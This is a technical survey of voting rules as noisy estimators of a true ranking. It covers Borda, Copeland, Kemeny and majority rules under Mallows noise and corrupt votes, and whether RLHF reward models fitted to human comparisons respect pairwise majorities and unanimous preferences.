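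If all estimates have the same variance, then all PM-c rules, modal ranking and every scoring rule with strictly falling points are accurate in the limit on any network, but plurality can fail. The proof requires that voters with many conversations don't put too much weight on a few of them. The ranking of a voter with few contacts is then correlated with those of only a few others, and a voter with many contacts has averaged so many estimates that their ranking is almost certainly right.

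If the estimates of some alternatives are noisier than those of others, Borda and modal ranking can fail but PM-c rules remain accurate. When the estimates are normal, the better alternative's estimate minus the worse one's is also normal and has a positive mean, so a voter ranks the better alternative higher more than half the time, however unequal the variances are.

Borda can fail even without a network. Suppose a, b and c have true qualities 10, 9 and 6, and the estimates of a have a standard deviation of 5, while those of b and c have a standard deviation of 1. Voters rank a above b 58% of the time, a above c 78% of the time, and b above c 98% of the time, so the majority is correct on every pair. But the expected Borda score is 1.36 for a and 1.41 for b. Borda favors b because b beats c almost every time, while the noise in the estimates of a makes a lose to c 22% of the time.

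On some networks, no rule that treats voters alike works. In a star, everyone at the edge might adopt the opinion of the person at the centre. If that person formed it independently, all the votes repeat one noisy ranking and adding voters doesn't help. Procaccia and colleagues avoid this case by placing the noise in conversations instead of in people. Their guarantee also holds only in the limit of many voters, so it doesn't show how many more votes are needed when votes are correlated.

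### Real votes, and choosing a rule by its stability

Testing these assumptions requires votes on questions with known answers. Andrew Mao, Procaccia and Yiling Chen collected such votes from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2013. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, the noise in some of these settings was far from what the Mallows model predicts, which is partly why they study weaker conditions. Shah and Wainwright cite several studies in which Bradley–Terry models and their variants fit real comparisons poorly. Majorities can still be right when these models fit poorly, because they require only that the correct order of each pair be more likely than the reverse.

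Most real datasets have no known correct ranking. Berker and colleagues split the voters at random and choose the rule whose outputs on the two halves agree most. They apply this method to several such datasets, including 25 city elections held in the United States between 2008 and 2012. The elections had 4 to 25 candidates and used instant-runoff voting, a form of single transferable vote. In 21 of them, some rule gave the same ranking on both halves in every split, but that rule varied between elections. Instant-runoff voting was the least stable rule in some of the elections.

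Formula One changed its points system in 2003 and 2010. Treating each race as a voter, Berker and colleagues find that both changes made the season's ranking of drivers more stable, and that the newer systems were more stable than Borda. Averaging was the most stable way to combine the scores that 136 reviewers gave to proposals for telescope time. Even so, the rankings from the two halves of the data disagreed on 36% of the pairs of proposals, whereas unrelated rankings would disagree on 50%. Taking the highest score raised the disagreement to 41%, and taking the lowest raised it to 44%.

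If every vote is reversed, the method provably switches from plurality to veto and vice versa, as it should. It also provably chooses plurality over any other available scoring rule if only the first place in each vote carries information and the profile is large enough. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters alike can have both properties and also always keep the same rule when two groups for which it chose that rule are merged. Another weakness is that moving an alternative up in some votes can make the method switch to a rule that ranks that alternative lower.

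As noted earlier, a stable rule can still be wrong. Always returning alphabetical order would be perfectly stable, for example. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only those that treat all alternatives alike, but the problem remains. Suppose 200 voters vote in exactly the proportions of the earlier example, with 102 for a b c, 96 for b c a and 2 for c b a, and we split them into halves of 100. Borda returns b a c on both halves in nearly every split. Majority rules return a b c on one half and b c a on the other in about two splits out of three, because a leads b only narrowly. The method would choose Borda and put b first, although a wins every pairwise majority and a b c is the most frequent vote.

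## What if voters disagree about the truth or some votes are corrupted?

If voters have different true rankings and a rule is applied to noisy copies of them, the noise can turn a clear majority into a minority, and Borda's rule is safer than any PM-c rule. If voters share one true ranking but some votes are corrupt, pairwise majorities are usually safer. At a fixed noise level, they tolerate the same share of corrupt votes regardless of the number of alternatives, while a few per cent of voters can overturn a Borda result.

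### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study a system in which software predicts how people would vote on each new decision and a voting rule combines the predictions. They developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. Each time a donation arrives, someone has to decide which organisation, such as a food pantry or a housing authority, should receive it. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who each answered about 100 questions comparing two possible recipients on seven features, such as distance from the donor. A model trained on a person's answers then predicts how that person would rank hundreds of recipients.

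Formally, voter i has a true ranking σᵢ*, and the predicted ranking is a Mallows sample around σᵢ* with noise φ. The aim is to get the result the same rule would give on the true rankings. The voters' disagreements are real, so the rule should preserve them.

Kahng and colleagues argue that the Mallows model suits this case better than it suits human judgement, because the predictive models learn from pairwise comparisons and make pairwise errors. These models predict about 90% of comparisons correctly, but the value of φ this implies depends on how far apart the compared alternatives are in the voter's ranking. If they were neighbours, φ would be 1/9, and the Mallows model would almost never misorder two alternatives 30 places apart. Kahng and colleagues therefore assume that the 90% is the accuracy of comparing the voter's first alternative with the one in place κ. With κ = 30, φ is about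 0.9.

### What Borda guarantees

Let p > 1/2 be the accuracy of the predicted comparisons, and choose any c between 0 and 1. Kahng and colleagues prove that there is a constant T, which depends only on p and c, such that if a's average Borda score in the true rankings exceeds b's by at least 2Tκ ln κ points, Borda puts a above b in the predicted rankings with probability at least 1 − c^n. The probability of error falls exponentially with the number of voters, and the required gap doesn't grow with m.

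By the geometric tails of the Mallows model, a sample moves an alternative s or more places in a given direction with probability at most φ^s/(1 − φ). For a's average score to fall by s, the voters' individual losses must add up to at least ns. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to divide this loss among the voters gives at most

(2e · (n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ))^n.

Since φ^s shrinks much faster than s grows, a large enough s makes the expression in brackets as small as we like. The same bound covers a rise in b's score. The two alternatives can change places only if a's score falls by s or b's score rises by s.

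The theorem doesn't cover small gaps, and Borda can get those wrong with any number of voters. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and φ = 0.8. Half the voters rank a first, the other half rank it 60th, and everyone ranks b 31st. The average positions are 30.5 and 31, so without errors Borda puts a above b. But errors can only move a first-placed alternative down, by four places on average here, while errors in the middle of a ranking cancel out. In the predictions, a's average position is therefore about 32.5, and Borda puts b above a if there are enough voters.

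Noise shifts an alternative's average position by at most φ/(1 − φ) places. With enough voters, Borda therefore keeps the order of any two alternatives whose true average positions differ by more than 2φ/(1 − φ). This threshold is two places at φ = 1/2 and 18 at φ = 0.9, however long the ranking.

### How a clear majority can flip

Kahng and colleagues also prove that, for any φ between 0 and 1 and any m ≥ 3, some profiles have a majority ranking in which every margin is a fixed share of the votes, yet the predicted votes very probably have a different majority ranking. When that happens, every PM-c rule reverses at least one pair.

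Kahng and colleagues use two groups of voters. The larger group, a share α of the total, ranks x first, followed by a₁, a₂ and so on. The smaller group keeps the other alternatives in the same order but ranks x last. Suppose there are ten alternatives, φ = 1/2 and α = 68%. Then x beats every other alternative by 68% to 32%, and the majority ranking is x a₁ a₂ … a₉.

The voters who prefer x to a₁ rank them next to each other, so a third of their predictions reverse the pair. The voters who prefer a₁ rank x nine places lower, and only 0.8% of their predictions reverse it. The share of predictions with x above a₁ is

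0.68 × 2/3 + 0.32 × 0.008 ≈ 45.6%.

The same calculation gives x about 52% against a₂, and more against the alternatives below it. The predicted majority ranking is therefore a₁ x a₂ … a₉. With 1,000 voters, a₁ beats x with probability above 99.9%, and adding voters makes this wrong result even more likely.

With noise, the comparison between two alternatives depends more on how far apart voters rank them and less on how many voters prefer each one. At φ = 1/2, a voter who ranks two alternatives next to each other contributes an average lead of 1/3 of a vote to the predictions, while a voter who ranks them nine places apart contributes 0.98. Sixty-eight voters of the first kind therefore contribute a total lead of about 23 votes, less than the 31 or so from 32 voters of the second kind.

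On the true votes in this example, Borda returns a₁ a₂ a₃ x a₄ … a₉, and its expected scores on the predicted votes give the same order. Borda is therefore consistent here, but it ranks x fourth. The theorems compare each rule with its own result on the true votes, so they don't show which rule's result is better. Someone who believes that a 68% majority should decide would reject Borda here even if the predictions were perfect.

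The construction also suggests when majorities are safe. A voter's prediction keeps any pair in the right order with probability at least 1/(1 + φ). A majority with share α therefore survives, given enough voters, if α/(1 + φ) > 1/2, or

α > (1 + φ)/2.

The threshold is 56% at φ = 1/9, 75% at φ = 1/2 and 95% at φ = 0.9. The logarithmic bound on the number of samples assumes that all voters share one true ranking, so α = 100% for every pair. This is above the threshold for any φ < 1, so the negative result doesn't contradict the bound.

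### What the simulations test

Kahng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 voters, 40 alternatives and values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model centered on a fixed order with probability p, and otherwise on its reverse, with p = 1, 0.7 or 0.5. They then added a second round of Mallows noise and counted how often Borda reversed each pair. Reversals became more frequent as φ rose and quickly became rarer as the gap in average Borda score widened. They saw no reversals with p = 1 and φ up to 0.3.

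Kahng and colleagues tested only Borda, so the simulations don't show how often PM-c rules fail in practice. PM-c rules would probably have done well on these profiles too when p is 1 or 0.7, because the second round of noise then shrinks the expected majority for each pair without changing its winner. A majority can flip only if the two sides differ systematically in how far apart they rank the alternatives. This could happen in the food project if, for example, most voters slightly prefer one pantry and a minority strongly object to it, but they don't report whether it does. They chose Borda for the deployed system partly because it is easy to explain. Users can see a recipient's average position in the predicted rankings of each group of stakeholders.

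### Majorities with some corrupt votes

Suppose again that there is one true ranking. Liu and Moitra let an adversary inspect all n samples and replace a share η of them with any rankings. The adversary could be a group of colluding voters or stand for careless or faulty data.

For PM-c rules, the earlier proof needs one change. The right order of a pair leads by at least δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) per sample on average. Replacing a sample that has the pair right with one that has it wrong reduces the total lead by 2, so the adversary can reduce it by at most 2ηn. If η < δ/2, every PM-c rule still returns the true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε when

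n ≥ 2/(δ − 2η)² · ln(m(m − 1)/(2ε)).

At φ = 1/2 the limit is one corrupt sample in six. With ten alternatives, ε = 0.05 and 5% of samples corrupt, 250 samples are enough, compared with 123 when none are. Liu and Moitra call settings like this trivial because majority votes solve them, and too restrictive because typical samples must put most alternatives close to their true positions.

Above the limit, a small group of voters can change much of the ranking. Suppose there are 100 alternatives, φ = 0.9, and a random 6% of voters all submit the true ranking with its neighbours swapped (a₂ a₁ a₄ a₃ and so on). The honest votes favour the right order of each swapped pair by less than 5% of all votes, so with enough voters the majority reverses all 50 pairs, and every PM-c rule returns the swapped ranking.

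### Why pairwise information isn't enough

Liu and Moitra measure the error of an estimate by the square root of the sum of squared displacements, where an alternative's displacement is the number of places it is from its true position. In the example with swapped neighbours, this error is √m = 10. They give an algorithm whose error is at most of order

η ln(1/η)/(1 − φ),

which doesn't depend on m. It works for η < 0.1, runs in polynomial time, and needs on the order of (m/η)² samples, times logarithmic factors. For the example above, (m/η)² is about 2.8 million, so the guarantee is far more expensive than majority voting when majority voting works.

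The algorithm is a robust variant of Borda's rule. It estimates each alternative's average position and sorts the alternatives by these estimates. Corrupt votes that shift the averages together must also spread the votes unusually far in some direction, and the algorithm detects this and reduces their influence. The normal amount of spread depends on the true ranking, which is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the ranking, uses it to calculate the normal spread, and repeats with the improved ranking.

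No method can do much better. Liu and Moitra show that if two Mallows models have the same φ and their true rankings are close, the share of samples an adversary must replace to make one look like the other is, up to a constant factor, (1 − φ) times the distance between the rankings. An adversary who can replace a share η of the samples can therefore hide differences of order η/(1 − φ) between the true rankings.

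Their other theorem shows that no method that sees only a fixed number K of alternatives from each voter, such as one pairwise comparison, can have an accuracy independent of m. The proof uses two models with φ = 1 − η/(2K), one with the true ranking a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ … and the other with a₂ a₁ a₄ a₃ …. On any K alternatives, the models differ so little that an adversary who controls a share η of the votes can hide the difference completely. In a complete ranking, each of the roughly m/2 swapped pairs gives weak evidence about which model is right. Together, the pairs separate the models by a total variation distance of order η√m/K, as long as √m is at most K/η. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event.

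The theorem doesn't formally cover a PM-c rule that receives complete rankings. But the positional estimator uses only the pairwise majorities from those rankings, and the example with 6% corrupt votes shows that the estimator has the same weakness.

Liu and Moitra also say that a single outlying sample can usually corrupt a maximum likelihood estimate badly. For the Kemeny rule, this is true only when the result is close. Replacing one vote changes each pairwise margin by at most 2, so it can't change the ranking if the majorities are consistent and every margin is greater than 2.

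### Breakdown formulas for Borda and Copeland

Le Caillec and colleagues study networks of computers that each hold one ranking and repeatedly average their data with their neighbours'. Their *breakdown function* gives the smallest share of votes an adversary must change to move the result by a given Kendall tau distance. They bound it using the *stability radius*, which is how far the averaged data can move before the ranking changes.

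For Borda, the radius is Δ/√2, where Δ is the smallest gap between two average positions. For Copeland's method, it is the smallest distance of any pairwise share from 1/2. Under the Mallows model this equals (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)), or δ/2. Dividing the radius by twice the largest possible length of one vote's data vector gives a share of corrupt votes that can't change the result:

- **Copeland:** (1 − φ) / (2(1 + φ) · √(2m(m − 1)))
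- **Borda:** Δ / (2 · √(m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/3))

For fixed φ, the Copeland bound shrinks as 1/m and the Borda bound as 1/m^1.5. Both are very conservative because they assume that the full length of each corrupt vote's vector can go toward the one change that matters. Under Copeland's method, one vote changes a pairwise share by only 1/n, so an adversary must replace a share δ/2 of the votes to flip even the closest pair. At φ = 0.6 that share is 12.5%, while the Copeland bound for seven alternatives is 1.4%.

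The actual limits depend on what the corrupt voters submit. The table shows the share of corrupt voters at which the first pair is ranked in the wrong order, assuming φ = 0.6, a large number of votes, and a random set of corrupt voters.

| Corrupt votes | Borda, m = 7 | Majorities, m = 7 | Borda, m = 30 | Majorities, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two neighbours first, better one last | 8% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
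| True ranking reversed | 35% | 20% | 38% | 20% |

For majorities, the limit is (1 − φ)/2 in every case. Borda weights each vote by the number of places between the two alternatives, so its limit is Δ/(m − 1 + Δ) for votes that put them at opposite ends of the ranking and Δ/(1 + Δ) for reversed votes.

### What the contamination experiments show

Le Caillec and colleagues ran their main experiment with 3,000 voters, seven alternatives and φ = 0.6, with between 1% and 45% of voters submitting the reversed ranking. Early in the averaging process, Copeland's method broke at lower contamination than Borda, which fits their limits of 20% and 35%, but later it had a smaller error. They call the reversed ranking the worst case, which is true for majorities but not for Borda, so the experiment overstates Borda's robustness to a targeted attack.

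In smaller networks, they recorded the lowest contamination at which any trial gave a wrong result. With 500 voters and 5 to 15 alternatives, this level was 10% to 16% for Borda and 8% to 12% for Copeland's method. With 100 voters, it was 1% for both, the lowest level they tested. This measure includes ordinary sampling error, since 100 honest votes at φ = 0.6 sometimes give the wrong ranking.

They also compared four rules without a network, using 100 votes on eight alternatives with φ = 1/2 and 30% of them corrupt. The table shows the average Kendall tau distance from the true ranking over 100 trials.

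| Rule | Corrupt votes random | Corrupt votes around the reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Median position | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Random votes shrink the majorities but don't change their direction. If 30% of votes are random, the correct order's lead falls by 30%, so a majority rule needs about twice as many samples. Random votes hurt Borda more, because Borda counts how far apart each vote places two alternatives, and a random ranking of eight places them three apart on average.

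The figures in the last column don't match the stated set-up, in which the corrupt votes are exact copies of the reversed ranking. The 70 honest votes favour the correct order of two neighbours by about 23 votes on average, so 30 exact reversals would more than cancel that lead. Most majorities between neighbours would then be wrong, and the Kemeny ranking would typically have several pairs in the wrong order. A distance of 0.58 is about what we would expect if the corrupt votes were drawn with noise φ = 1/2 around the reversed ranking. The comparison is still informative, but it describes a milder attack than the one stated.

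Le Caillec and colleagues also tried repairing a rule's output by swapping neighbours whenever a majority prefers the opposite order. After these swaps, the rankings from Borda and Copeland's method were about as close to the votes as the Kemeny ranking.

### Voting rules as error-correcting codes

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, treat the votes as repeated transmissions of one message, the true ranking. They assume only that the average distance between the votes and the truth is at most t, and nothing about how the errors arise. Some errors are impossible to correct. If half the voters report the truth and half report it with the top two alternatives swapped, the average distance is 1/2, and no one can tell from the votes which half is right.

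Their rule lists every ranking whose average distance from the votes is at most t, since any of these could be the truth. It then returns the ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any ranking on the list. For example, with t = 1.5 and five votes, two for a b c and one each for a c b, b a c and c a b, the possible truths are a b c, a c b and b a c. The rule returns a b c, which is at most one swap from each.

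The result and the truth are both within an average distance t of the votes, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2t apart. Procaccia and colleagues show that, apart from rounding, no rule can guarantee a smaller Kendall tau distance when the number of votes is even and t isn't too large. If the number of votes is odd, their proof requires that number to be large.

The Kemeny rule has the same 2t guarantee without requiring t as an input, because the Kemeny ranking is at least as close to the votes as the truth is. A PM-c rule also has this guarantee when the majorities are consistent, since it then returns the Kemeny ranking. When they aren't, Copeland's method and the positional estimator are within 5t of the truth, because their total distance from the votes is at most four times the smallest possible.

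These guarantees don't improve with more votes. Under the Mallows model with ten alternatives and φ = 1/2, a vote has about 7.3 of the 45 pairs wrong on average, so the 2t bound allows up to 14 wrong pairs. But with 55 such votes, any PM-c rule orders all 45 pairs correctly with 95% probability, because random errors cancel out.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their rule on Mao, Procaccia and Chen's Mechanical Turk votes, in which workers ranked four images by number of dots, or four puzzle positions by distance from the solution. There were 40 profiles of about 20 votes at each of four difficulty levels. The rule had a clearly lower average error than eleven others, including Borda, Kemeny and Copeland. But its input included the true average error t, which a user wouldn't know. The rule kept its lead when t was moderately overestimated, and sometimes lost it when t was underestimated.

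### Choosing a rule for each disturbance

| Disturbance | Better choice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy predictions of voters with different true rankings | Borda | Average positions differ by more than 2φ/(1 − φ) |
| The same, but every true majority is large | Either, depending on which result the voters want | Each majority exceeds (1 + φ)/2 |
| Random junk votes | Kemeny or Copeland | Enough honest votes to outweigh the noise |
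| Colluding voters who target one pair | PM-c rules | Their share is below (1 − φ)/2, or δ/2 if the adversary chooses which votes to replace |
| Many voters who submit the exact reverse of the truth | Borda | Their share is below Δ/(1 + Δ) |
| A larger corrupt share than majorities withstand, with long rankings | Liu and Moitra's algorithm | Complete rankings, under 10% corrupt, and a very large sample |
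| Errors of unknown form with a small average size | Kemeny | None, but the error can be as large as 2t |

None of these guarantees covers an election with both disagreement and cheating. A system that predicts votes and uses Borda is protected against prediction errors, but a few participants could still gain influence by training their models to put a rival last. Its designers could limit this by capping how far apart one voter can place two alternatives, though a tighter cap moves the rule closer to a majority vote.

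## Do reward models trained on human comparisons respect pairwise majorities?

Reward models trained on human comparisons do not always respect pairwise majorities. The usual way to fit them can reverse a majority preference, and sometimes even a unanimous one, no matter how many comparisons people supply.

A reward model scores the outputs of a language model. To build one, developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit scores to their answers. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores rank every output, so fitting them is a kind of rank aggregation, with people as the voters and outputs as the alternatives.

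*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning from human comparisons against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks a above b, then a scores higher than b. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) relaxes the PM-c condition by requiring the scores to reproduce the majority ranking only if the reward model can express it.

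Ge and colleagues model each alternative as a point x in a space of d features, and its reward is the inner product of x with a vector θ. Such linear rewards can't express every ranking. For example, if a, b and c lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the only possible rankings are a b c and c b a. They assume that each voter's own ranking comes from some θ.

### The standard fit follows Borda

The standard approach uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a to b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward. Fitting it means finding the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable.

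Suppose first that rewards can take any values and people compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each alternative's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An alternative with a higher reward has a better chance against every rival, so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by wins, which is Borda's rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and illustrates it with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so the fit ranks red first.

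### How the fit can overrule everyone

Borda never reverses a unanimous preference, but a linear reward fitted in the same way can. Ge and colleagues prove this with six alternatives in three close pairs. The table gives an example in which 60% of voters have θ = (1, 1) and 40% have θ = (−1, 0). The last column is the Bradley–Terry fit to their complete rankings.

| Alternative | Features | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Fitted reward |
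|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.281 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but the fit ranks c above c′, which violates Pareto optimality. The fit also violates PMC, because the majority ranking is a a′ b b′ c′ c, which the model can represent with θ = (1, 1).

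The two groups both prefer c′ to c but disagree about every other pair. On a disputed pair, a large reward gap makes one group's answers very improbable, so the disputes keep the fitted θ short, at about (0.26, 0.02). Because θ is short and c′ and c are nearly identical, their rewards are nearly equal whichever is higher, and the shared preference for c′ has almost no influence on the fit. The direction of θ then depends on the disputed pairs, whose alternatives are farther apart.

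With unrestricted rewards, the fit would respect the unanimous preference for c′ over c but still violate PMC. Out of five possible wins, c′ averages 2.6, b′ 2.4 and c 1.6, so c′ would rank above b′ although 60% of voters prefer b′. Borda's weighting therefore causes the PMC violation, while the linear restriction causes the fit to go against the unanimous preference.

The theorem covers a broad class of convex loss functions, not just the Bradley–Terry one. The published proof contains a slip. It moves c′ further left than up, so a voter with θ = (1, 1) would prefer c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note the error and say that a different θ repairs the proof.

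More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that both conditions can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Their construction uses more alternatives as the degree rises, so the polynomial's added flexibility doesn't prevent the failures. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters.

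A linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared alternatives point in all directions equally and have the same length, provided that at least two voters have different directions. It still fails PMC, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here. If a share p of voters has one direction and the rest another, PMC requires the first direction when p is above one half and the second when it is below, so a few voters can swing the result from one extreme to the other. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise may be better in many applications.

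### Copeland scores with two constraints

One repair is to replace all the answers about each pair with one copy of the majority answer. If some linear reward agrees with every majority, scaling up its θ brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. Any reward that reverses a majority has a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair, so the fit satisfies PMC.

It still fails Pareto optimality, as does every linear rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair. Sometimes no linear reward can express the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse the majority on at least one pair. It treats narrow and unanimous majorities the same, and in some profiles it reverses a unanimous preference.

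Ge and colleagues therefore add unanimity as a separate constraint. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. Compute each alternative's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats.
2. Put first the alternative with the highest score that some θ can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

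Each check is a small linear programme, and the rule solves at most on the order of m² of them. If a linear reward can express the majority ranking, the Copeland order passes every check and the rule returns it, so the rule satisfies both conditions. Unlike Copeland's rule, the Kemeny rule can be adapted without scores, by returning the best ranking that a linear reward can express. But Ge and colleagues show that this version can reverse a unanimous preference.

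### The simulation of 2026

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-alternative example with the positions and the 60–40 split in the table. The simulated voters made random errors in their answers. Rawat varied the number of comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000 and used thirty random seeds per setting.

The standard fit violated both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) more often as the data grew, and at 2,000 comparisons per pair it violated both in all thirty runs. The Copeland-based rule never violated Pareto optimality, and its PMC violations fell to zero by 100 comparisons per pair.

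The constraints explain much of this success. If Rawat's noise scale of 50 multiplies the reward differences, as in the usual formula, a voter prefers c′ to c in only 62% of answers. Five such answers would rarely reveal a unanimous preference, so the fact that the rule always satisfied Pareto optimality suggests that it was given the unanimous pair as an input. For a and a′ the majority in the answers is only 52% to 48%, and a plain Copeland count would need about 1,600 comparisons per pair to order a, a′ and b, b′ correctly with 95% probability. The linear rule needs far fewer because these four alternatives lie on one line, so any θ that puts a above b also puts a above a′ and b above b′.

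Both methods ranked *a* first and left the minority equally badly off. The simulation confirms the theorem on an example designed to produce the failure, but it doesn't show how often real reward models fail.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that standard training satisfies PMC in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each pair then has a 1–0 result, so an alternative's number of wins is both its Borda score and its Copeland score. If the labels contain no cycle, the fit recovers the labels' ranking. Xiao and colleagues prove this for unrestricted rewards. It also holds for linear rewards, because with one label per pair the standard fit is the same as the fit to majorities. However, Hollender and Kraiczy give a single-voter example in which limiting the length of θ makes the fit reverse one of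 the voter's preferences.

In this argument, the "majority" on each pair is one person's answer. Suppose we label each of the three colour pairs by asking a randomly chosen member of the group. The label is blue over red with probability 60%, blue over green with probability 60%, and red over green for certain. The three labels match the group's majority ranking only 36% of the time and form a cycle 24% of the time. The fit always satisfies PMC with respect to the labels, but it usually doesn't match what most of the group prefers.

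Xiao and colleagues call the agreement largely incidental, a result of tight labelling budgets. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend fitting the majority's answer, which gives the Copeland ranking if rewards are unrestricted.

### When a linear reward can satisfy the conditions

Ge and colleagues' rule needs some θ that respects every unanimous preference. Such a θ exists if every voter's ranking comes from a θ, but real voters may not fit that assumption. Nasipuri and colleagues ask when a linear reward can satisfy a given set of preferences. This is impossible exactly when positive multiples of some of the required differences (preferred alternative minus the other) add up to zero. For example, if a, b and c are the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the ranking b c a requires b − c = −1 and b − a = +1, which add up to zero. If the number of alternatives m is at most d + 1, where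 d is the dimension, and the points are in general position (for three points in a plane, not on one line), every ranking is possible.

Otherwise, they allow a correction to each alternative's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. The corrections can't be used to score new outputs, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for each preference it misses.

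The experiment used 500 questions from a deliberation dataset. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model, giving 2,000 alternatives in total, each with 768 features. The table shows the average share of preferences that each linear reward reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
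| Smallest corrections | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Corrections and a penalty for missed preferences | 0.4% | 1.7% |

This is better evidence than the simulation that the standard fit overrules real majorities. But the counts appear to cover the same preferences the methods were fitted to, so they don't show which reward would rank new outputs best.

### Shares instead of majorities

Some researchers reject majorities as the standard. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained to maximise reward may always give the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal those shares, but they do set upper limits, because the share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed its share of votes against its strongest rival. Kim and colleagues set the output probabilities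 in proportion to these limits. For the five people choosing a colour, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0 for green, which equal the true first-choice shares.

They prove that no method can guarantee every group some representation and also always choose a Condorcet winner, because giving that winner all the probability leaves none for anyone else's favourite. An adjustable setting trades one goal off against the other. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, moving the setting towards the majority raised the chosen film's chance of beating a random film from 60% to 78%, but cut the least-represented group's representation from 49% of its proportional share to 0.

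*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* defends standard training by how useful the resulting model is, on average, to people with diverse preferences. By that measure, the model is close to the best possible if the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs. This doesn't conflict with Ge and colleagues' result, because a model can go against a majority's preference and still be very useful on average.

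### Noisy judges or different wishes

Caragiannis and colleagues use PMC because it helps a rule find a true ranking from noisy votes. Ge and colleagues think people can legitimately disagree about how an AI system should behave, so they treat PMC as a requirement of fair treatment. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adapts other such requirements, including Condorcet consistency, to reward models.

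If the five people choosing a colour are noisy judges of one true ranking, the right answer depends on the noise. Under the Mallows model, the most likely ranking is blue, red, green. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most likely ranking puts red first, because comparisons with green also count as evidence, as they do for Borda on Plackett–Luce data. If the five simply have different tastes, there is no true ranking. Blue satisfies the majority, red is nobody's last choice, and a 60–40 mixture of blue and red gives each group its share.

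PMC requires nothing when the majorities form a cycle, and whether more annotators remove cycles also depends on this distinction. With one true ranking and Mallows noise, cycles disappear as annotators are added. With differing preferences, cycles can persist, and if the preferences are unrelated, cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows, according to Xiao and colleagues. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead attributes this near-certainty to a growing number of annotators, but with three outputs and random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% however many annotators there are.

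With only one label per pair, developers can't tell whether annotators are noisy or really disagree. They could find out by asking several people about the same pair and asking each of them more than once. People who contradict themselves are noisy, while people who each answer consistently but disagree with one another want different things or hold different views.
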